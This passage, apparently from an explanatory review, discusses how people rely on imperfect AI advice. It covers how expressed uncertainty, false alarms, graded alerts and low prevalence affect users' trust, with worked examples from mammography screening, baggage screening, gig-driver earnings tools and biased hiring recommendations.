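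That return to 2.0 could mean that participants lost trust and regained it, or that they never stopped following the advice. If they never stopped, their performance would have recovered as soon as the advice did. Peters and Scharlau favour the view that use of the advice stayed stable. Participants' reports of how much they used the advice also returned to the starting level.

The effect on users' trust is less clear. The results section and discussion report that trust fell once the advice became very poor and did not recover, but the abstract says it rose. The positive coefficient for trust fits the abstract, unless the researchers reversed the scale. The behavioural results are safer to rely on until someone resolves this discrepancy.

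Peters and Scharlau also told half of the participants to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice. The instruction did not protect them during the bad phase. It may have slightly reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but they also benefited less from right advice.

The two experiments may conflict less than they seem. In both, people's accuracy largely recovered. The lasting effect in the betting game was that people staked less money on a judgement, and Peters and Scharlau did not measure this. Their participants could also judge each image for themselves, so they relied less on the system's advice.

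Both experiments lasted for one or two sessions, and neither tested professionals at their work. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 had measured trust, mostly by asking people about it. The studies usually judged success by short-term task performance. Little is known about how a radiologist's trust changes over a year with the same product, when she may use it for hundreds of cases between confirmed errors.

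### When a range prevents an error

*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did follow people who used a tool in their own work. The 51 participants were gig drivers who carried passengers or delivered food through platforms such as Uber and DoorDash. An AI tool recommended when they should work and estimated what they would earn. Each driver saw one of four displays: a single weekly estimate, an estimate for each day, ranges for the week and each hour, or the same ranges with more cautious wording. The ranges ran from a pessimistic figure (the 10th percentile of past earnings) to an optimistic one (the 90th).

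Ranges increased trust in the tool, although the researchers had predicted that they would reduce it by making the tool's errors more visible. Cautious wording and more detailed estimates also made drivers more willing to rely on the tool, even when their trust was low. Both trust and willingness to rely on it depended on how accurate drivers thought its estimates were.

A range may help because it changes what counts as an error. Suppose the tool predicts that a driver will earn $600 in a week, and the driver earns $520. The single estimate is off by $80, but a range of $450 to $750 would have included the result. If future weeks resemble past ones, about 80% of weekly earnings will fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles, while hardly any will match a single estimate exactly.

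The drivers had real money at stake, which makes the result more convincing than a similar one from an imaginary task. But each group had only about 13 drivers, and the approach does not transfer easily to screening. A driver can check whether one day's earnings fell inside the range, but a radiologist can't check a 40% probability of cancer against one woman's result, because she either has cancer or doesn't. The radiologist can judge that figure only by looking at many cases given the same probability.

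### The cost of too much doubt

Even if doubt softens the penalty for errors, it would be a mistake for a developer to make a system express it all the time. The Brier score shows why. Three hypothetical systems each make the same 100 judgements and get 90 right. The third states low confidence in 20 judgements, 8 of which are wrong.

| Stated confidence | Penalty for right answers | Penalty for wrong answers | Total |
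|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every case | 0.2 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| 60% on every case | 14.4 | 3.6 | 18.0 |
| 60% on 20 cases, 95% on the rest | 2.1 | 4.7 | 6.8 |

The system that always expresses doubt gets the smallest penalty for its errors but the worst total score. If a system is right more than 77.5% of the time, stating 60% confidence on every case scores worse than stating 95%, because 77.5% is halfway between the two.

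People seem to penalize expressions of doubt similarly. In the betting game, five correct answers given with low confidence reduced later earnings by about a fifth. In the logic puzzles, participants accepted only about one in seven correct answers given with low confidence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, "I'm not sure" lowered participants' confidence in an AI search engine and made them agree with it less often.

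Whether a system expresses doubt on the right cases matters more than how often it does so. In the puzzle experiment, another group saw doubt on the placements where the AI's own estimates were most uncertain, rather than on those the researchers knew to be wrong. Given a random pair of one wrong and one right placement, these estimates would identify the wrong one only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Participants deferred to the expressed doubt but made no better decisions, and the researchers conclude that such doubt can do more harm than good.

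When the board contained other pieces that matched the description, the AI models' error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but their uncertainty barely changed. Their doubt was therefore least useful as a guide when participants most needed it. Someone who used such a system for long enough would see it express doubt about many correct placements and confidence in many wrong ones, and would have good reason to ignore both.

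## Screening when targets are rare

Two thirds of the mammograms in the British experiment showed cancer, and about a quarter of the bottles in the pharmacist trial held the wrong drug, but in routine breast screening only about one woman in 100 has cancer. When targets are this rare, almost all the errors that users notice are false alarms, and a missed target can go unnoticed for years.

### A thousand cases and ten targets

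Suppose an AI system screens 1,000 cases, ten of which contain a target. It flags nine of those ten (a sensitivity of 90%) and clears 891 of the other 990 (a specificity of 90%). A prevalence of 1% is realistic for mammography. The systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence in reading screening mammography* gives a range of 0.71% to 1.22% for studies that included cancers found between screening rounds.

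| | Target | No target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Cleared | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 flags are right, so the system's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its flags that are correct, is 8.3%. The PPV depends heavily on prevalence:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

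At 30% prevalence, which is common in laboratory experiments, the same system would have a PPV of 79%. At 10% prevalence, its PPV would be 50%, and at 0.1% it would be less than 1%.

The system makes 100 errors, of which 99 are false alarms and one is a miss. A person who examines the flagged cases will find that 11 in every 12 flags are wrong. She will not see the miss, which is among the 892 cleared cases. She might recognise the target easily if she looked closely at that case, but she has no particular reason to. Even if she re-examined 100 cleared cases at random, she would have an 89% chance of not picking the miss. The system therefore seems far too cautious to her, and she may ask for a higher threshold, which would reduce false alarms but cause more misses that she never hears about.

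### Marking cleared cases as unsure

Now suppose the system marks 60 of the 892 cleared cases as "unsure", and she examines these as well as the 108 flagged ones. For simplicity, assume she finds every target in the cases she examines.

| | No marks | Miss is among the 60 | Miss is not among the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 108 | 168 | 168 |
| Targets found | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Targets left in unexamined cases | 1 in 892 | 0 in 832 | 1 in 832 |

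She does 56% more work and finds either one more target or none. If the system chose the 60 cases at random, they would include the miss 6.7% of the time, and she would need an average of 892 extra examinations for each extra target. If the marks included half of all misses, she would need an average of 120 extra examinations.

The user can't easily tell which kind of system she has. In a batch of 1,000 cases, either 59 or all 60 of the marked cases turn out harmless, so even excellent marks look useless from day to day. To find out whether the marks work, a hospital would have to collect misses over many thousands of cases and check how many the system had marked.

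### What frequent false alarms do

People who hear many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, had 122 airport security screeners inspect simulated X-ray images of cabin bags with help from an explosives detection system of varying reliability. When the system raised an alarm on 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half of its correct alarms on targets that were hard to see. The researchers recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond whenever fewer than half of the alarms are correct.

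A PPV of 30% is high for real screening. If one bag in 100 contained a bomb, a system with 90% sensitivity and an unchanged false-alarm rate would have a PPV of about 4%, and real bombs are much rarer than that. The US National Academies warn that screeners of checked luggage may come to expect every alarm to have a harmless cause, which could make them less likely to identify a real threat.

Ignoring alarms is sometimes reasonable. In the 1,000-case example, the system raises 11 false alarms for every target it flags, so examining the flagged cases is worthwhile if missing a target is more than 11 times as bad as an unnecessary examination. That is surely true of a bomb, and probably of most cancers. A screener who ignores flags because "they are nearly always wrong" is considering only their PPV. She would do better to compare it with the risk in the cleared cases, which is about 74 times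 lower.

False alarms can also draw attention away from a target elsewhere in the image. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems on human-machine system performance*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) at the Swiss research centre CASRA tested 115 professional screeners. In some bags that contained a gun or knife, the explosives detection system marked a different spot. Screeners missed more knives in these bags.

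### Graded alarms

A graded or "likelihood" alarm signals doubt about flagged cases by dividing alerts according to how probable a target is, for example into red alarms and yellow warnings. A yellow warning means only that there might be a target, so users may not count it as an error when there is none.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared three alarm systems in a simulated chemical plant. Forty-four students calculated chemical orders while a system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. After an alert, the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, which they could not inspect themselves. All three systems gave 68 alerts and were equally good at separating faulty containers from sound ones.

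| System | Alert | Number | PPV | Alerts that participants acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Two levels | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three levels | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Participants acted on a similar number of alerts with each system, but graded alarms helped them choose alerts that were more often correct. Assuming they picked at random among alerts of the same colour, they made about 22 unnecessary repairs with the single red alarm, 10 with two levels and 9 with three. Both graded systems significantly reduced unnecessary repairs, but the number of faulty containers left unrepaired did not differ significantly.

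The yellow warnings in the three-level system show the weakness of this remedy. About six faulty containers received yellow warnings, but participants acted on only one yellow warning in 34. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that participants treated yellow like green. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people acted on 99% of red alarms but only 31% of yellow warnings, so grading may concentrate the cry-wolf effect on the weaker alerts. In the 1,000-case example, an "unsure" mark would have a PPV of at most 1.7%, far lower than that of any warning in these experiments.

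However, participants had good reason to ignore the yellow warnings. They lost two points for either an unnecessary repair or a missed fault, and the researchers had told them the PPVs. The best way to avoid losing points was to ignore any alert more likely to be false than true. By that standard, participants with the single red alarm acted too often. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a weak warning if a miss could cost a life.

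Other studies found no benefit from graded alerts. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots watched for conflicting air traffic while doing a tracking task. They did no better with a three-level alert than with a two-level one.

Xin Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked 18 students to find forbidden items in X-rays of subway passengers' bags. An automated system gave one of two messages, "danger" or "safe", or one of four graded messages. Six students used a system that was right 90% of the time. Its graded messages had the following expected frequencies in 100 images.

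| Message | Images | With a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 27 | 24 |
| Warning | 7 | 3 |
| Possible safe | 9 | 2 |
| Safe | 57 | 1 |

"Possible safe" works like the "unsure" mark in the 1,000-case example. Only 9 of the 66 images that the system classified as safe got this message, but they included two of its three misses, so the doubt was well placed. Yet these students separated dangerous bags from safe ones less well with the graded messages (d′ of 1.87) than the system did alone (2.56), and significantly less well than with the simple messages. With the less accurate systems, the type of message made no significant difference. The doubtful messages may have led students to overrule good advice, but this result comes from six people and needs to be replicated.

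Zhou also tested a version that hid the bags it labelled safe. Students with the 70% accurate system found this unacceptable, since it would have hidden 9 of 30 forbidden items. Those with the 90% accurate system were willing to let it sort the bags, although it would still have hidden three.

### How well uncertainty picks out errors

Marking 60 cases is useful only if the system tends to be less certain when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than 242,000 photographs of the retina from 32 datasets. Neural networks classified each photograph as showing signs of a disease or not, and several methods estimated how uncertain each decision was. The researchers then removed the most uncertain decisions, as if referring them to an eye specialist, and measured the error rate among the rest.

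The table compares two of the methods for one network. "Simple confidence" uses the network's probability for the answer it chose. "Altered copies" runs 20 slightly changed versions of the photograph through the network and measures how much its predictions vary.

| | Simple confidence | Altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma: error rate after handing over 10% | 14.5% | 10.8% |
| Glaucoma: share the AI could keep with 5% errors | 43.7% | 60.8% |
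| Macular degeneration: error rate after handing over 10% | 18.6% | 12.2% |
| Macular degeneration: share the AI could keep with 5% errors | 4.7% | 57.3% |

For diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, no method let any of the networks keep more than 6% of the photographs at a 5% error rate, so specialists would have had to read at least 940 of every 1,000. Using the altered copies was also worse than using simple confidence at ranking errors for this disease, so a method that works for one disease may fail for another.

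Disagreement within an ensemble, measured by the standard deviation of its predictions, did worse than simple confidence for every disease and network. But the five members shared the same image-processing layers and differed only in a small final layer, which limited how much their predictions could vary. An ensemble of fully separate networks might do better.

These error rates count misses and false alarms equally. When targets are rare, the error rate can therefore be low despite many misses. Calibration can also be good in that case.

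The same problem affects conformal prediction, a method that returns one or more possible answers and uses cases with known outcomes to control how often the right one is included. Jebeli and colleagues found that this rate ranged from about 86% to 95%, close to the intended 90%. A system could hand over any case for which it returns both "healthy" and "disease". But the guarantee applies to all cases together, so a system could meet it and still miss most of the targets.

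### A system that stays silent when unsure

A system can give no advice on unclear cases instead of marking its doubt. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of such a system in the German breast screening programme that included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI. The paper's authors include staff of Vara, which makes the system.

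The software tagged 56.7% of mammograms "normal", classed 1.5% as highly suspicious, and gave no advice on the remaining 42%. Radiologists saw the "normal" tag from the start, but an alert about a suspicious mammogram appeared only after they had judged it unsuspicious. The alert therefore could not narrow their first search the way AI marks may have in the eye-tracking experiments.

| Alerts in the AI group | Number |
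|---|---|
| Shown to a radiologist | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed her assessment | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

About 9% of the alerts shown led to a cancer diagnosis, close to the PPV in the 1,000-case example. Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts. Only cancers that appear in the next few years will show whether they were right to dismiss the other 1,156.

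After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while recall rates were similar (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). These results are encouraging, but the researchers did not assign mammograms to the groups at random. Some radiologists read the "normal" mammograms in the AI software and then switched to other software for the rest. The researchers adjusted for this and reached the same conclusions in several further checks.

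The "normal" tag might also make radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with the tag and 30 seconds on those without advice, but the tagged ones were probably easier. The software also classified the control group's mammograms without showing radiologists the result, which allows a rough comparison.

| Mammograms the AI classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
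|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (13 per 100,000) | 25 (23 per 100,000) |

Radiologists found cancer less often in these mammograms when at least one of them used the AI software, as one would expect if the tag made them relax. But they also recalled slightly more of these women, which one would not expect. With only 45 cancers in total, the difference in cancer detection is on the border of statistical significance, and the two groups of women may have differed, so the data don't settle whether the tag made radiologists relax.

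Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal". Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer mammograms to read, and the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower and cancer detection 16.7% higher than in the control group. However, the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag would have been missed. Radiologists had recalled 1,905 women to find these, or about 95 per cancer, compared with 7 per cancer in the AI group as a whole.

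### What to automate, delegate and disclose

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested when an AI should decide alone, when it should leave the decision to a person, and what it should show that person. Lay participants, who could search the web, judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each statement was true, then calibrated the estimates.

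In the first stage, 1,501 participants saw the AI's probability for every statement. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but they were right on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, they judged 62% of statements correctly. When it was confident, they did worse than if they had followed it. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain about than on those it was most unsure of.

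This suggests that the AI should decide a case if it is more likely to be right than a person who has seen its estimate. Here, that meant automating every statement to which the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%. In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants tried five arrangements. The times are averages over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero.

| Arrangement | Correct | Time per statement |
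|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 s |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 s |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 s |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing its estimate | 74.7% | 16 s |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 s |

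Giving people only the cases the AI was uncertain about produced the best results and saved more than half of the participants' time. Seeing the AI's estimate made no significant difference in those cases, perhaps because an estimate of "about 50%" adds little to what people can find out themselves. Showing estimates as one of three levels worked as well as showing exact probabilities, which supports simple displays.

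Participants did not follow the confident AI closely enough, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer and more accurate OpenAI model, handing some cases to people would still be best, but the gain over full automation would be negligible.

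A screening programme could not copy these thresholds, because about 65% of the statements were true and the researchers counted both kinds of error equally. If an AI put a woman's chance of cancer at 5%, clearing her automatically would be right 95% of the time, but doing so for 1,000 such women would miss 50 cancers. The method can give misses more weight, but the AI would then have to hand over many more cases.

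### Too many referrals and too little attention

Each case that the system hands over leaves the reader less time for the others. In the 1,000-case example, a reader with eight hours could spend about 4.4 minutes on each of the 108 flagged cases. If the system also marked 60 cases "unsure", she would have 2.9 minutes for each case. If it marked 500 "unsure", she would have 47 seconds, and might start to miss targets that the system had correctly flagged.

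The opposite risk is that readers pay less attention to unmarked cases. The British readers caught 39% of the AI's misses when they used it, down from 71% alone. Suppose that an "unsure" mark brings readers back to 71%, but that they relax on unmarked cases and catch only 30% there. If *q* is the share of the AI's misses that carry a mark, the marks help overall when

71*q* + 30(1 − *q*) > 39

This holds when *q* is above 22%. Marks that covered half of the misses would raise the share of misses that readers catch to about 50%, while 60 random marks would lower it to about 33%. If readers relaxed and caught only 10% of the unmarked misses, *q* would have to be above 48% for this to hold.

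No study described here has measured how much readers relax when a system marks its doubtful cases. A hospital could find out by leaving the marks off a random sample of mammograms and comparing how often readers catch cancers that the AI cleared. The sample would have to be very large, since at the rate in the example it would take about 9,000 cleared cases to expect ten misses.

### Job applications, where no outcome exposes the error

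In mammography, a biopsy or a later diagnosis eventually shows whether the AI was right. Recruiters rarely find out, because they never learn how well the applicants they rejected would have done the job. Dell'Acqua could score recruiters' decisions only because he had the applicants' results from a mathematics test.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied how people respond to biased recommendations when there is no right answer to contradict them. They asked 528 American adults to choose three of five applicants to interview for each of up to four jobs. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so choosing three qualified applicants meant favouring one group. Participants made the first choice without AI, then saw simulated recommendations that were either balanced or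 biased. The researchers based the moderate level of bias on tests of three real language models.

The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | AI favoured white applicants | Participants favoured white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Strong bias towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
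| Moderate bias against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Strong bias against white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted strong bias a little, but still followed it about nine times in ten. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were swayed by them. When the AI was strongly biased against white applicants, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white applicants than when they had no AI.

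The experiment probably made it easier to follow the AI than it would be with real applicants. The four applicants were about equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break the tie. They had only four minutes, most had little experience of hiring, and nobody's job depended on the outcome. Still, recruiters often have to choose quickly between similar applicants.

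Each recommended applicant in this experiment was qualified, so no single recommendation was a visible error. The bias appears only when someone compares many recommendations. Even an unbiased system that favoured each group half the time would favour the white applicants in five searches in a row about one time in 32, so a recruiter who fills a few jobs a year could easily overlook the pattern.

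Advice that signals doubt would not necessarily help her either. Developers can calibrate a hiring system only against recorded outcomes, which may be the decisions of earlier recruiters. If those recruiters favoured white applicants, a system that copies them can be confident and well calibrated to their decisions. An employer can test for this bias by submitting the same résumés under different names and comparing the recommendations, without needing to know who would do the job best.
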